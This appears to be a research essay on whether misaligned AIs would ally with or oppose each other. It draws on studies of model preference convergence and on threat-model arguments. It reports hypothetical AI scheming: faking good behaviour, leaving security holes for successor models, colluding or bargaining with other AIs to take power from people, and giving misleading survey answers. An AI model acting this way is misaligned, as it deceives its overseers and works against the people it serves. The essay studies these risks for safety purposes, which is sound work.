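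An experiment in *Narrow RL Induces Broad Behavior Changes in LLMs* bears on this second mechanism. Jiao, Kozlowski and Evans used reinforcement learning to maximize a model's payoff in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, where a player can gain by betraying a partner who cooperates. The partner always cooperated, so the model learned to betray it. The model then became more selfish in other tests, including one in which a player decides how much of a sum to share with someone who has no say. This shows that training on one game can change how a model treats others elsewhere, but the selfishness isn't spite, because the harm to the other player is only a side effect of keeping the money.

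An AI might also learn spite by imitating people. According to a review that Macé and colleagues cite, people who take revenge often don't seem to be thinking about deterrence. In economic games, they retaliate against partners they know they will never meet again. An AI that learned from records of such behaviour could learn to retaliate for no further purpose. Some people want much harsher punishment. Althaus and his co-authors report that 11 to 14 percent of survey respondents in the United States, Britain and Pakistan, and 19 to 25 percent in China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey, consistently supported creating a hell to punish evil people forever. They warn that the questions were abstract, the online samples unrepresentative and many answers inconsistent.

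*Outraged AI* (2025) compared people and language models in a game where an observer sees one player divide money with another and can pay to punish an unfair division. The observer gets no direct benefit from punishing. The study concluded that the models gave more weight to emotion than to cost when they enforced fairness. The models reported these emotions in their answers. A model that punishes unfairness might want others to be treated fairly without wanting to harm the offender for its own sake.

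The fourth mechanism is faulty generalization, in which an AI extends a useful habit of punishing to cases where it serves no purpose. Suppose a group of AIs learns to cooperate because anyone who cheats will be punished forever. If the threat works, nobody cheats or gets punished during training, so training never corrects an AI for being too harsh. When someone does cheat, perhaps by accident, the AI might carry out the threat in full. Macé and colleagues add that a simple desire to punish might be easier for a network to learn than how to calculate which punishments would do any good.

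Macé and colleagues give no probability that any of this will happen, and they aren't confident that developers could make a misaligned AI less spiteful. Developers might have to predict which motives an AI would acquire early in training and which of these would survive into its final goals. Macé and colleagues consider the problem worth some of their effort because current knowledge doesn't rule out a solution and some of the remedies might take few resources.

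### Tests of spite in current models

Taylor's *Measurement Research Agenda* sets out how researchers might test for spite. She counts a behaviour as a preference only if a model shows it across a wide range of situations, including ones unlike its training. The planned experiments included training a model to be spiteful in simple games, or to help a spiteful user, and then checking whether it was spiteful elsewhere. Taylor was fairly uncertain whether results from current models would apply to much more advanced ones. The Center on Long-Term Risk, the British charity that published her agenda, now studies how spitefulness, sadism and punitiveness emerge in language models as parts of larger personas.

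Ramamoorthy, Dhorajiya and colleagues (2025), in *neuralFOMO*, tested eight models from different developers in a simpler way. A model chose among four options, each of which gave some points to it and some to another model. It could change its choice after learning whether it was ahead or behind, and again after seeing what the other had supposedly chosen. The table lists one set of options, together with the values of λ for which each would be best:

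| Option | Points for the model | Points for the other | Best if λ is |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 7 | below 0.17 |
| B | 4 | 1 | 0.17 to 0.67 |
| C | 2 | -2 | 0.67 to 0.75 |
| D | -1 | -6 | above 0.75 |

The models behaved very differently. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick moved towards options that heavily penalized the other model, even when they lowered its own score, while Mistral Small 3.2 consistently chose cooperative ones. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 kept choosing option B and gave ethical reasons for it, though in this set it lowers the model's own score by one point and the other model's by six. In another set, a Qwen model began cooperatively but gave up four points to lower its opponent's score after seeing an aggressive choice. It did this on the last turn, so deterrence is unlikely to be the reason.

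But these choices aren't good evidence of spite as a final goal. A model told that it is behind may treat the game as a contest and lower its opponent's score in order to win. Option B could also reflect a wish not to finish behind. Ramamoorthy and colleagues acknowledge that their games are simpler than real interactions. They also gave the models questionnaires about envy, but warn that a model may give answers that sound acceptable or report emotions it doesn't have.

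### Reasons to expect agreement

Human writing contains cruelty and fanaticism, but much more agreement that suffering is bad and that people should keep their promises. Macé and colleagues say that few people want to seriously harm others regardless of what those others have done. Vengefulness, however, is found everywhere. An AI that took after people would therefore be more likely to be vengeful than to hate everyone. Two such AIs might get along well until one thought the other had wronged it, and then they would be opposed.

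Developers also train their models against cruelty. Anthropic, for example, trains its Claude models to follow a written set of principles, and *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* suggests using such methods to discourage hatred of outsiders and a taste for harsh punishment. Training may instill an aversion to cruelty even if it fails in other respects. Tomasik notes that the AI in MisconfiguredMinds might have learned enough about human values to avoid creating the worst agony, while a paperclip maximizer might simulate people in unbearable pain if the results were useful. If several misaligned AIs had kept an aversion to cruelty, they would agree in that respect.

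Tomasik also thinks human values are unlikely to drift to the worst extremes because people have similar brains and share basic instincts. He cautions that an AI has no such instincts to restrain it, and that it could understand what its makers meant without caring.

Even serious errors in training wouldn't make AIs opposed if every developer made the same ones. Suppose, as before, that each AI has a 10 percent chance of having some value reversed. If the errors are independent, 18 percent of pairs will be on opposite sides. If they all come from one mistake in a dataset that every developer uses, there is a 10 percent chance that all the AIs have the value reversed and a 90 percent chance that none do, so no two of them will be opposed.

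## Whether misaligned AIs would be closer to each other than to people

We need to compare how much two AIs agree with each other against how much each agrees with human values to predict who would side with whom. If both AIs want to prevent suffering, this shared goal gives neither a reason to side with the other against people, because most people want that too. If both had acquired the same unintended goal, each would get more of what it wanted with the other AI in charge than with people in charge.

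### When shared errors outweigh shared human values

The following original model makes the comparison. Treat human values as a list of weights, scaled in the same way as each AI's. Each AI's list then has a part that points in the same direction as human values, and the remainder is its departure from them. Suppose both AIs have a cosine similarity of r with human values, and their departures have a similarity of e with each other. The similarity between the AIs is then

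r² + (1 - r²)e.

The first term comes from the human values that both AIs have kept, and the second from their departures. Suppose r is 0.5. If the departures are independent and there are many features, e is about 0 and the AIs have a similarity of 0.25, so each is closer to people than to the other AI. If e is 0.6, perhaps because both AIs learned from the same faulty feedback, their similarity is 0.70 and each is closer to the other AI. Setting the formula equal to r and solving for e gives the threshold. The AIs are closer to each other than to people if

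e > r/(1 + r).

| Each AI's similarity to people (r) | AIs' similarity if departures are independent | AIs' similarity if e is 0.6 | Threshold for e |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.60 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.33 |
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.92 | 0.47 |

The more misaligned the AIs are, the less similar their errors have to be for the AIs to be closer to each other than to people. But they may still not be close. If r and e are both 0.1, the AIs' similarity is about 0.11, so each would care about the other's success roughly as little as about people's.

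The AIs' departures from people's goals can also point in opposite directions. If r is 0.5 and e is -0.6, the AIs' similarity to each other is -0.20. One AI might want far more wilderness than people do and the other far less, so each would rather have people in charge than the other AI.

People also disagree among themselves, so no single list describes them all. Carlsmith notes that many people want pleasure and status mainly for themselves, their families and their communities. Suppose each person has a similarity of 0.7 with average human values, each of two AIs has a similarity (r) of 0.5 with that average, and people's departures from the average are unrelated to the AIs'. Each AI has a similarity of 0.35 with any particular person. If e is 0.2, the two AIs have a similarity of 0.40 with each other, so each is closer to the other AI than to any particular person, but closer still to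 average human values.

These numbers also depend on which outcomes are possible. If extremal Goodhart, discussed above, made similar goals diverge in very powerful AIs, r and e might both fall towards zero. Two AIs' goals would then be about as unrelated to each other as to people's goals, and the AIs could stay allied only through a bargain.

### Whether AIs would make the same errors

Nobody knows r or e for any AI's final goals, but researchers have measured how much current models' choices agree with each other and with people's. Arguments about e start from how similarly AIs are trained.

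In Carlsmith's example, GPT-6 leaves a security hole for a later model, GPT-8, because it expects them to share a goal. Carlsmith notes that their goals wouldn't have to match exactly. If AIs' values were much closer to each other's than to people's, GPT-6 would still do better by its own standards with AIs in power than with people in power.

Carlsmith expects AIs' values to be closer to each other's than to those of "some given human" by default, unless different training drives the AIs apart. This claim is easier to satisfy than one about average human values would be. Among the less standard reasons an AI might fake good behaviour, he worries most about AIs having similar values and coordinating with each other.

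Errors in human feedback are one reason to expect misaligned AIs to depart from people's goals in similar ways. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky argues that raters' mistakes are regular and predictable, not random. If raters everywhere overrate flattering answers, AIs from rival developers could all learn to value flattery, whereas random mistakes would have no such common effect.

*Making deals with early schemers* (2025), from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, gives reasons to be less confident that AIs' goals would converge. (A schemer is an AI that behaves well in order to gain power later.) An AI that cares only about itself would not care whether its successor succeeds, however similar the two are. Developers could also change the training data between models to make one misaligned model's goals less likely to match the next one's. In the model above, this would lower e without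 raising r, so each AI might end up closer to people than to the other, even though neither would be better aligned.

Redwood Research adds that many misaligned AIs may be unsure what they would value after thinking it over, which would make them less certain that other AIs would agree with them. A reader replied on Redwood Research's blog that an AI could be unsure of its own values and still expect misaligned AIs to converge on similar ones, as some people expect humans to.

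AIs' goals might also be very strange. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Carlsmith finds it plausible that current models' motivations would look quite alien if we understood them. But as of November 2025, he had seen no especially worrying case of an AI going rogue to pursue a strange goal. Models that misbehaved mostly did so for recognisable reasons, such as finishing a task or being helpful, or perhaps because they had come to value power or survival for its own sake. Strangeness would lower r, but e depends on whether different AIs are strange in the same way. Recognisable motives don't guarantee agreement either, since two AIs that each want to survive are indifferent to each other's survival.

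If similar training reliably gives AIs similar goals, a common argument for expecting misalignment becomes weaker. The argument is that human values are a tiny fraction of all possible goals, so training is unlikely to produce them. Like the random-goals argument, it depends on training picking goals more or less at random. If training doesn't, developers might only need to find a method that reliably produces goals people can live with. Until they find one, they could just as reliably give every AI the same wrong goal.

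### Loyalty to AIs as a group

An AI might want AIs to hold power because they are AIs, whatever they would do with it. Carlsmith points out that such an AI could hide its misalignment and help other AIs take over without expecting anything in return. People often form groups based on broad similarities, sometimes with no clear idea of what the group stands for, and AIs might do the same. They might also adopt the moral view that liberating AIs is good in itself.

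Carlsmith considers it speculative that AIs would be loyal to each other, and he warns against reading human psychology into them. Scheming could serve almost any ambitious goal, and loyalty to other AIs is a quite specific one, so anyone who expects it needs to explain why training would produce it. He allows that less explanation is needed if scheming earns high scores and training therefore actively draws out whatever goals would make a model scheme.

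In the model above, this loyalty would be a feature that AIs care about and people don't. If it made up a third of the squared length of each AI's departure, and the rest was independent, e would be one third. With an r of 0.5, the AIs would then be exactly as close to each other as to people, so a mild loyalty wouldn't be enough to make them closer to each other. Even two very loyal AIs might agree that AIs should rule but want opposite things for the people they ruled.

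An AI could also be loyal only to itself. Carlsmith imagines one that likes paperclips but would gladly work for a future version that liked staples, because that version would still be "me". Such loyalty would unite successive versions of one model, but not models from different developers.

### Alliances between AIs with unrelated goals

Unlike AIs that share a goal, AIs that are indifferent to each other's goals help each other only if they expect something in return. If one AI helped another in an experiment, that alone wouldn't show whether they shared a goal or were bargaining.

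In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky describes such a bargain between an AI that makes paperclips and one that makes staples. People have the paperclip maker check the staple maker's designs for tiny machines, and the staple maker promises half the universe to any AI that approves them. The staple maker doesn't need to know that the checker wants paperclips. Yudkowsky expects twenty superintelligences with different goals to cooperate with each other but not with humanity, because people couldn't reason reliably about the AIs' code and so couldn't take part in these deals.

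*Cooperation with and between AGIs* describes the same worry in political terms. It responds to the hope, in the Foresight Institute book *Gaming the Future*, that a variety of AIs would reproduce the checks and balances of the US constitution. The AIs might check each other but still act towards people like a government that nobody checks.

Another problem with a deal between an earlier model and a later one is that by the time GPT-8 could do its part, it would already have had GPT-6's help and could keep everything. Yudkowsky thinks AIs could solve this by predicting each other's choices. Carlsmith compares the idea to Parfit's Hitchhiker, in which a driver will rescue a stranded traveller only if the driver predicts that the traveller will pay once they reach town. Travellers who would refuse to pay never get the ride, so it is better to be someone who would pay. But Carlsmith thinks Yudkowsky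 assumes too quickly that AIs could cooperate this way. Yudkowsky usually has in mind AIs vastly more capable than people, while Carlsmith is discussing AIs somewhat above human level in a world that people still control.

In *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans*, Ruthenis finds such predictions plausible but unnecessary, because frequent communication would be enough for AIs to ally against people, as it was for the colonial powers in the earlier comparison. In the essay's example, a member of a tribe offers to help one of two rival powers trap the other. Both powers soon learn of the scheme, the rival makes a better offer than the tribe could, and the two powers cooperate at the tribe's expense. Similarly, people might offer an AI two more paperclips today while other AIs were discussing how to divide the galaxy with it.

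In the first reply to the essay, a critic disputed this history, saying that the colonial powers mostly raced and fought each other for territory, and that tribes sided with one power or another. The Cherokee fared much better than the Susquehannock or the Pequot, apparently in part because of the allies they chose. Ruthenis asked how often colonised peoples ended up better off by playing the powers against each other. The critic said that outcomes varied greatly, but not that this generally helped. Even the Cherokee lost most of their homeland in the 1830s, when the United States forced them west.

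Ruthenis also expects AIs to be able to agree on something like a values handshake and build a successor that serves them all. People couldn't safely join the agreement, because they wouldn't know how to check whether an AI shared their values. If they did, they would have built an aligned one already. *AI 2027 Response* doubts that the AIs could manage it either. In the scenario it discusses, an American AI and its Chinese rival jointly build a successor to serve both. But a model's values are fused with the rest of the network, so extracting them and putting them into another system might take too long. The AIs might prefer to fight, or to let chance decide which of them to eliminate.

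Ruthenis calls the AIs "mutually hostile", which could mean that they are rivals for resources or that their goals are opposed. The difference matters for an alliance. Suppose two AIs that don't care about people take an amount H from them and split it equally. In the λ model, where each AI values its own share minus λ times the other's, each gains

(1 - λ)H/2.

Suppose two AIs take resources worth H from people and split them equally, and each counts the other's share as a loss, weighted by λ. If the AIs are indifferent to each other, λ is 0 and each gains half of H. If λ is 0.5, each gains only a quarter of H, and if λ is 1, neither gains anything. Similarly, colonial powers that hated each other could both gain from sharing a conquest only if each valued its own new land more than it minded the other's new land.

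An AI whose goals are opposed to another AI's might do better to join people against it. If A and people took H from B and split it equally, A would gain H/2 from its own share and λH from B's loss. If λ is above zero, that is more than A would gain by joining B. If λ is zero, the two alliances are worth the same to A, so its choice would depend on which side could offer more and which it could trust to deliver what it offered.

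### Whether people could make a better offer

Redwood Research thinks people could often be better partners than later AIs for early misaligned AIs, which it defines as those with at most about a 1 percent chance of gaining significant control of the future. People already exist and can negotiate openly, whereas a later AI can't agree to anything in advance. Developers could pay an early misaligned AI through a foundation that represented its interests. In return, the AI might reveal its misalignment, stop sabotaging safety research or help make later models safe.

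Redwood Research guesses that most things AIs might value are more "orthogonal" (unrelated) to human values than "diametric" (opposed). If so, people would be mostly indifferent to what an AI did with the resources it was paid in a deal, and their main loss would be the resources themselves.

Whether an AI would accept an offer from people rather than help a later AI depends partly on how many resources it could use. Suppose it sees a 2 percent chance that the later AI will take over and repay its help with half the universe. People offer it a thousandth of the universe, and it thinks there is a 50 percent chance that they will keep their promise. If its utility is proportional to its resources, helping the later AI is worth 1 percent of the universe on average, and the human offer only 0.05 percent. But if it could never use more than a thousandth of the universe, the human offer gives it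 a 50 percent chance of getting everything it wants, compared with 2 percent from helping the later AI.

AIs may find the human promise hard to believe. People have often broken promises, and developers sometimes train models on made-up facts, so an AI might suspect that the foundation was made up too. Redwood Research is tentatively optimistic that developers could overcome this doubt, for example by setting aside the money in advance and keeping smaller promises to AIs now.

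Developers could also make it harder for AIs to bargain with each other. Another reader of Ruthenis's essay points out that an AI can run as a service that receives a short request, answers it and forgets it. It might check a patient's treatment and, milliseconds later, the stability of a building, without knowing who sent either request. Agents that work on one task for hours and keep notes don't run this way. Running AIs this way would also do less to stop ones that already shared a goal, since they could help each other without exchanging messages.

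### Whether partly aligned AIs would gather around human values

The critic who disputed Ruthenis's colonial history also predicts different alliances. AIs with random long-term goals would be misaligned with each other as well as with people. Partly aligned AIs would form a coalition around human values, the natural point of agreement for agents that each share some of them, and the rest might form a coalition against it. The critic compares the second group to the Axis powers, which allied out of necessity and would probably have fought each other if they had won. *Agenda*, a proposal for institutions that would let people trade with partly misaligned AIs, likewise predicts that few agents will share human goals perfectly or oppose them so strongly that cooperation is impossible.

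The critic's first coalition depends on partial agreement with people, while the second would need a bargain. The model of r and e shows when the first is likely. Suppose there are twenty AIs with an r of 0.5, and they consider merging into one successor that gives each AI's goal equal weight:

| | Independent departures | Departures with an e of 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Merged goal's similarity to human values | 0.93 | 0.59 |
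| Each AI's similarity to the merged goal | 0.54 | 0.85 |
| Each AI's similarity to human values | 0.50 | 0.50 |

If the departures are independent, averaging mostly cancels them out, and the merged goal is much closer to human values than any single AI's goal. Each AI would then do about as well by siding with people as by joining the merger. If e is 0.6, the merged goal keeps the departures the AIs share, and each AI has much more reason to join. If r is zero, averaging doesn't help, because the AIs have no human values to combine. Even a similarity of 0.93 wouldn't make the merged goal safe for a very powerful AI to pursue without limit, since similar goals can lead to very different outcomes at the extremes.

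An AI whose goals were closer to other AIs' goals than to people's might still refuse to join those AIs. Carlsmith thinks safety will depend less on whether AIs want the same long-term outcomes as people than on whether they reject certain actions, such as seizing power. An AI that wouldn't help with a takeover under any circumstances would be a poor ally for another AI, even if the two wanted all the same outcomes.

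## Whether the measured preferences of current models agree

Researchers can't yet read a model's final goals from its weights, but they can make models choose between outcomes and compare their choices. In most of the studies below, models agreed with each other, often more than people do. Some pairs of models, however, have unrelated moral rankings. A model's answers to survey questions also may not reliably predict what it would pursue.

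### From choices to utilities

For *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) wrote short descriptions of 500 outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%". They showed each model two outcomes at a time, asked which it would prefer, and made it answer A or B. In most experiments they asked each question ten times. They also reversed the order of the options, because a model with no preference often gives the same letter every time. In such cases, GPT-4o tended to pick A and Claude 3.5 Sonnet B. Averaging over both orders turns these answers into a 50–50 split, which counts as indifference.

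They then looked for a utility function that would reproduce the choices. Each outcome x has an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), which allows for inconsistent answers. The probability that the model prefers x to y is

Φ([μ(x) - μ(y)] / √[σ²(x) + σ²(y)]),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a number from a standard bell curve is below z. If x has an average utility of 1, y has an average of 0, and both variances are 1, the model should prefer x about 76 percent of the time. There are 124,750 possible pairs of 500 outcomes, so the researchers asked about only some of them. They concentrated on outcomes that seemed close in utility or had come up in few questions.

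This gives each model a list of 500 average utilities, and the cosine similarity between two models' lists measures how much the models agree. The lists are like the weights in the random-goals argument, except that each number applies to a whole outcome instead of a feature.

The method works only if a model's choices are fairly consistent, and the larger models' choices were. In the largest models, fewer than 1 percent of sampled sets of three outcomes formed a cycle, where the model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x. GPT-4o's utilities also stayed much the same when the researchers translated the questions into six other languages, added typos or put the questions after a long programming task.

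### Similarity rises with ability

Mazeika and colleagues compared models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other developers, ranging from one with half a billion weights to GPT-4o. The higher two models scored on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, the more similar their utilities tended to be, and this held across model families. The researchers call this "utility convergence" and compare it to the convergence of models' internal representations. They suggest that it comes from pretraining on overlapping data, but they didn't test this explanation.

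Part of the rise could come from larger models answering more consistently. A weak model often answers more or less at random, and random answers don't correlate with anything. Suppose the true correlation between any two models' utilities is 0.8, but noise makes up 60 percent of the variance in small models' measured utilities and 10 percent in large models'. Two small models would then have a measured correlation of 0.32 and two large ones 0.72, although the large models' underlying preferences were no more alike. Mazeika and colleagues did find that smaller models were less decisive and had more cycles in their preferences.

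High similarity can also hide opposition. Suppose 80 percent of the variance in two models' utilities comes from outcomes that nearly everyone ranks the same way, such as asteroid impacts and falling poverty. If the models' other preferences were exactly opposite, their correlation would still be 0.8 - 0.2 = 0.6. When the researchers had a model answer as various American politicians, the utilities of the simulated Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez correlated at 0.98. The lowest correlation, between Sanders and Donald Trump, was still positive, at 0.13.

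It therefore helps to look at contested questions separately. Mazeika and colleagues did this with 150 proposals for American policy, and most of the models clustered together politically. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, used 100 pairs of rival opinions, most of them political, such as gun control and gun rights. They told a model which opinion each AI in a group supported, then asked it to choose one. By varying the size of the majority, they could separate the model's own bias from its tendency to follow the others. Among the nine models tested, most pairs of models had positively correlated biases. The correlations were stronger between models in the same family, such as two sizes of Google's Gemma 3, than between models from different developers.

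### Whether models agree more with each other than with people

Some studies have also compared models with people, though on tasks that have little to do with final goals.

*Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (Nakayashiki and Watanabe, 2026) used 120 web documents in which people had highlighted passages for their own purposes. The researchers had 18 models from 11 developers rank every sentence by importance, and kept the top fifth. Two readers may choose the same sentence just because both tend to mark short sentences near the beginning, so the researchers subtracted the overlap that position and length alone would produce. They then divided the rest by the number of sentences each side had chosen.

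By this measure, agreement was 0.040 between two readers, 0.093 for the median pair of models, and 0.203 between GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5, which come from rival developers. In a typical document of 70 sentences, each reader or model chose 14. Two readers had about 4.1 choices in common, 0.6 more than the sentences' position and length would predict. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5 had about 8.7 in common, 2.8 more than predicted. No model agreed with readers reliably more than another reader did. The smallest models agreed with each other only about as much as readers did.

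Two features of the comparison raise the models' agreement relative to the readers'. First, it uses each model's top choices but a random selection from everything a reader marked. When Nakayashiki and Watanabe selected the models' sentences the same way as the readers', the gap in agreement between the GPT-5.4 and Claude pair and the readers halved, from 0.163 to 0.082. Second, all the models had the same instruction, while the readers had none. To test the instruction's effect, the researchers asked a model to predict what a reader would mark instead of ranking sentences by importance. Its agreement with its own earlier choices fell to 39 percent of the usual level. For comparison, two readers agree with each other 16 percent as much as a reader agrees with a second sample of their own marks. The instruction therefore explains a good deal of the agreement between models, though probably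 not all of it.

Hardy and Kim (2026), in *Knowledge without Wisdom*, had 16 models rate seven aspects of teaching from transcripts of primary school mathematics lessons, a task with a clearer standard of success. The models' ratings correlated more with each other than with those of trained experts. Hardy and Kim also compared the ratings with estimates of how much each teacher's pupils had learned. The match often got worse when they counted only the ratings on which three models agreed unanimously, which suggests that the models shared some mistaken idea of good teaching. They attribute much of the error to common pretraining.

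But the experts had watched videos of the lessons, while the models read only transcripts, so some of the shared error may come from missing information. Hardy and Kim attributed about a third of the variation in the size of the errors to particular models doing badly on particular transcripts, depending on the task or the prompt. They also found that models were more likely to err in the same direction than by the same amount.

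The earlier model's e (the similarity between two AIs' departures from human values) seems to be above zero for highlighting and rating lessons. Neither study measured it for preferences about the future, where it would matter most.

### Whether newer models are more alike

If models are becoming more alike, future misaligned AIs might have more similar goals than we would expect from today's models. Nakayashiki and Watanabe found an agreement of 0.056 between two models from 2024 and 0.178 between two from 2026. Agreement with readers rose almost as fast in proportion, from 0.013 to 0.037, but 0.037 is about as high as the agreement between two readers. The 2026 models were also more often large and closed, so the researchers couldn't separate the effect of a model's age from that of its size. Four OpenAI models released after the main analysis agreed strongly with the leading models in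 the study, but the newer of the four didn't agree more than the older ones.

*The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026), a larger study, found no general trend. Parikh asked 105 models for one-word answers to 96 short prompts, such as "Name a tree". Each model answered each prompt eight times. Oak made up 95 percent of the trees named, though only 31 percent of people in an older American survey named it first. In 28 categories, one answer made up at least 80 percent of the total. When Parikh asked for just a word, 46 percent of the answers were "serendipity". In 18 of the 20 categories with a comparable survey of people, the models' answers were more concentrated than people's.

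Parikh scored each model by how surprising its answers were, given the other models' answers. If other models give an answer with probability p, its surprisal is -log₂ p, so each extra bit means the answer is half as likely. Average surprisal ranged from 1.00 bit for Claude Opus 4.5, the most conventional model, to 5.30 bits for Microsoft's Phi-4. Successive GPT, Gemini, Grok and Qwen models became more conventional. Claude models did too until the fifth generation, when several moved away from the consensus. Claude Fable 5 scored 1.76 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 1.98, but Claude Opus 5.5 was closer to the consensus, at 1.35. When Parikh compared only models of the same tier, such as small models with other small ones, the overall trend was too weak to distinguish from chance.

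Naming a tree is very different from wanting something. The prompt "Name a virtue", one of the few about values, had the least concentrated answers. The most common, honesty, made up 23 percent.

### Whether pretraining or later training makes models alike

The cause of the similarity affects whether misaligned AIs would also have similar preferences. If it comes from pretraining, AIs whose later training goes wrong might still have much in common. If it comes from developers rewarding the same polite and cautious answers, it could disappear when that training fails.

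Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, traced repetitive answers to pretraining. They took a Llama model that had only been through pretraining and fine-tuned it on about a thousand examples. Thirty showed the format of a metaphor, but none used the topics in the test. The model then wrote 100 metaphors on each of five topics, and for four of the topics it clearly preferred one image, such as a river for time. The examples didn't contain these preferences, so the model must have acquired them during pretraining.

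The researchers then added one example with a chosen image for each topic. When the image was one the model already favoured, the model used it in 48 to 92 percent of its metaphors. A single example of an odd image, such as time as a sandwich, had no effect. The model adopted the sandwich metaphor only after about five to seven copies.

Most of this concerns how much one model repeats itself, but Fortier and colleagues also prompted three pretrained models from different developers to answer as an assistant would. All three most often compared doubt to a shadow and language to a bridge. They differed on time, which one model preferred to compare to a river and two to a thief, and each preferred a different metaphor for nostalgia (a time machine, a blanket and a ghost). These models had not been fine-tuned, so pretraining alone can produce some preferences that models share and others that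 differ between them.

Parikh's results are consistent with both pretraining and fine-tuning contributing to the agreement. OLMo 3.1, an openly documented model, made most of its move towards other models' answers in the first stage of fine-tuning, when its average surprisal at those answers fell from 5.88 bits to 2.44. Later stages lowered it only to 2.15. Some of the first drop occurred simply because the model learned to answer questions. The pretrained model already gave the highest probability to the consensus answer, out of the most popular answers, in 68 percent of categories, compared with 17 percent by chance. Fine-tuning made it give that answer more often.

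Later training can also make models' preferences diverge. Two DeepSeek models in Parikh's study came from the same pretrained model, but their most common answers differed in 40 of the 96 categories. Mazeika and colleagues deliberately changed a small Llama model's preferences. They used another model to simulate groups of American citizens voting on about 10,000 pairs of outcomes, then fine-tuned the Llama model to match the votes. On new questions, its agreement with the simulated majority rose from 73 to 91 percent.

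An unintended goal might be more like the sandwich than the river. Pretraining might make it unlikely at first, but a flawed reward could reinforce it far more than seven times. If two developers' rewards had different flaws, their AIs could have different goals even if they still agreed about trees and metaphors.

### Several rankings in one model

All these comparisons treat each model as having a single set of preferences. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) tested this assumption on seven open-weight models. The models compared 50 jokes, 50 cities by population, 50 isotopes by half-life and 50 kinds of people whom a runaway car might kill. The researchers varied the wording, labels and order of the options.

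Suppose a model usually chooses x over y and y over z. If it has one ranking and makes random errors of the same typical size for every option, it should choose x over z at least as often as it chooses x over y or y over z. The models broke this rule too often for chance to explain, even when the researchers kept the wording and order fixed. For example, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B would sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but it strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete.

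This is weaker evidence against Mazeika and colleagues' method than it may seem, because their utility function gives each outcome its own variance and so can break the rule without changing the ranking. But the function can't produce the cycle of athlete, executive and old woman, whatever the variances. The results may also differ because the models compared different things. Most people would find it easier to choose between ten dollars and an asteroid impact than between two jokes. Chawla and colleagues also used fairly small models, and Mazeika and colleagues found the fewest cycles in the largest models.

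Chawla and colleagues suggest that a model has several consistent rankings and uses different ones at different times. In most of their tests, a mixture of up to five rankings did at least as well as a single ranking at predicting choices they had set aside. Predicting people's choices about the runaway car also took a mixture. The ranking behind 59 percent of human comparisons protected children and pregnant women, while another, behind 26 percent, favoured doctors and executives at their expense. Google's Gemma 4 31B needed only one ranking, which resembled the first human one (correlation 0.68). However, models also needed several rankings when comparing the populations of cities, so some of these mixtures must reflect confusion about facts rather than competing values. The researchers haven't confirmed by other means that the separate rankings exist inside the models.

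If a model does have several separate moral rankings, a high average similarity between two models could be misleading. Suppose each of two models answers by one moral ranking 70 percent of the time and by its exact opposite 30 percent of the time. Their average preferences are identical, so their cosine similarity is 1. But if each picks a ranking independently, they will use opposite rankings 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 42 percent of the time, as would two copies of one model. Chawla and colleagues found a less extreme case in Qwen 3.6 35B and GPT-OSS 20B, whose overall moral rankings were similar although some of their separate rankings disagreed. GPT-OSS 20B and DeepSeek-R1 14B differed overall but had some similar separate rankings.

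Two models in the study were a clear exception to the general pattern of agreement. Gemma 4 31B and the older, smaller Gemma 3 12B come from the same developer, but their overall rankings of whom to sacrifice had a correlation of only 0.06. Models from the same developer can therefore have different moral preferences, at least when they differ in size and generation.

### From stated preferences to behaviour

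Two models could agree in a survey and still act differently. Mazeika and colleagues tested how well a model's utilities predict its answers to open questions, such as which painting it would save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60 percent of the time, while a small Llama model did so only 37 percent of the time. If two models had exactly the same utilities and each independently named its top option 60 percent of the time, both would name it in only 36 percent of cases. The test also measured only what models say, and their answers had no consequences for them.

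A model's stated preferences may not match its choices. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would give up about ten American lives to save one Japanese life, but Mazeika and colleagues note that it may deny this preference if asked directly. It isn't clear whether the model would follow its stated preferences or the ones its choices implied if it had to allocate medicine.

Other AIs can also change what a model supports. De Marzo and colleagues found that the probability of a model choosing the first of two opinions closely followed

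P = ½{1 + tanh[β(m + h)]}.

Here m is the balance of opinion among the others, from -1 if all support the second opinion to 1 if all support the first. The model's own bias is h, and β is how strongly it tends to follow the majority. The function tanh rises smoothly from -1 to 1. If β is 2 and h is 0.2, the model chooses the first opinion 69 percent of the time when the others are evenly divided. When 90 percent of them support the second, m is -0.8 and the probability falls to 8 percent.

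The researchers simulated groups of 50 copies of a model, updating one copy's opinion at a time. In more than 60 percent of the opinion pairs, a group of Gemma 3 27B copies could get stuck on the opinion that went against the model's own bias. AIs in a group could therefore come to agree by copying each other, whatever their separate biases. They might stop agreeing once they no longer saw each other's opinions. A strong final goal might resist this pressure better than an opinion about immigration does, but the researchers didn't test that.

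### Whether the agreement would extend to misaligned goals

Nearly all the models in these comparisons were trained to be acceptable assistants. Developers reward similar answers to questions about poverty, violence and discrimination, so well-trained models should agree about them. For example, Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models tended to be more strongly opposed to gaining power by force. A failure of training could remove the preferences that produce this agreement.

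Schemers would also be hard to detect with the surveys, because they would have reason to give the answers their developers wanted. Two schemers with unrelated goals could both say they preferred less poverty, and their measured similarity could be close to 1.

Even if two models answer honestly, their answers can match without their goals agreeing. Of the 20 example outcomes that Mazeika and colleagues list, 12 are about "you", such as "You receive $500,000". If GPT-4o and Claude both rate this outcome highly, their utilities become more similar, although each wants the money for itself. Two completely selfish models would have indifferent goals, like the AIs that each wanted "my own reward", but the cosine similarity of their utilities could still be 1.

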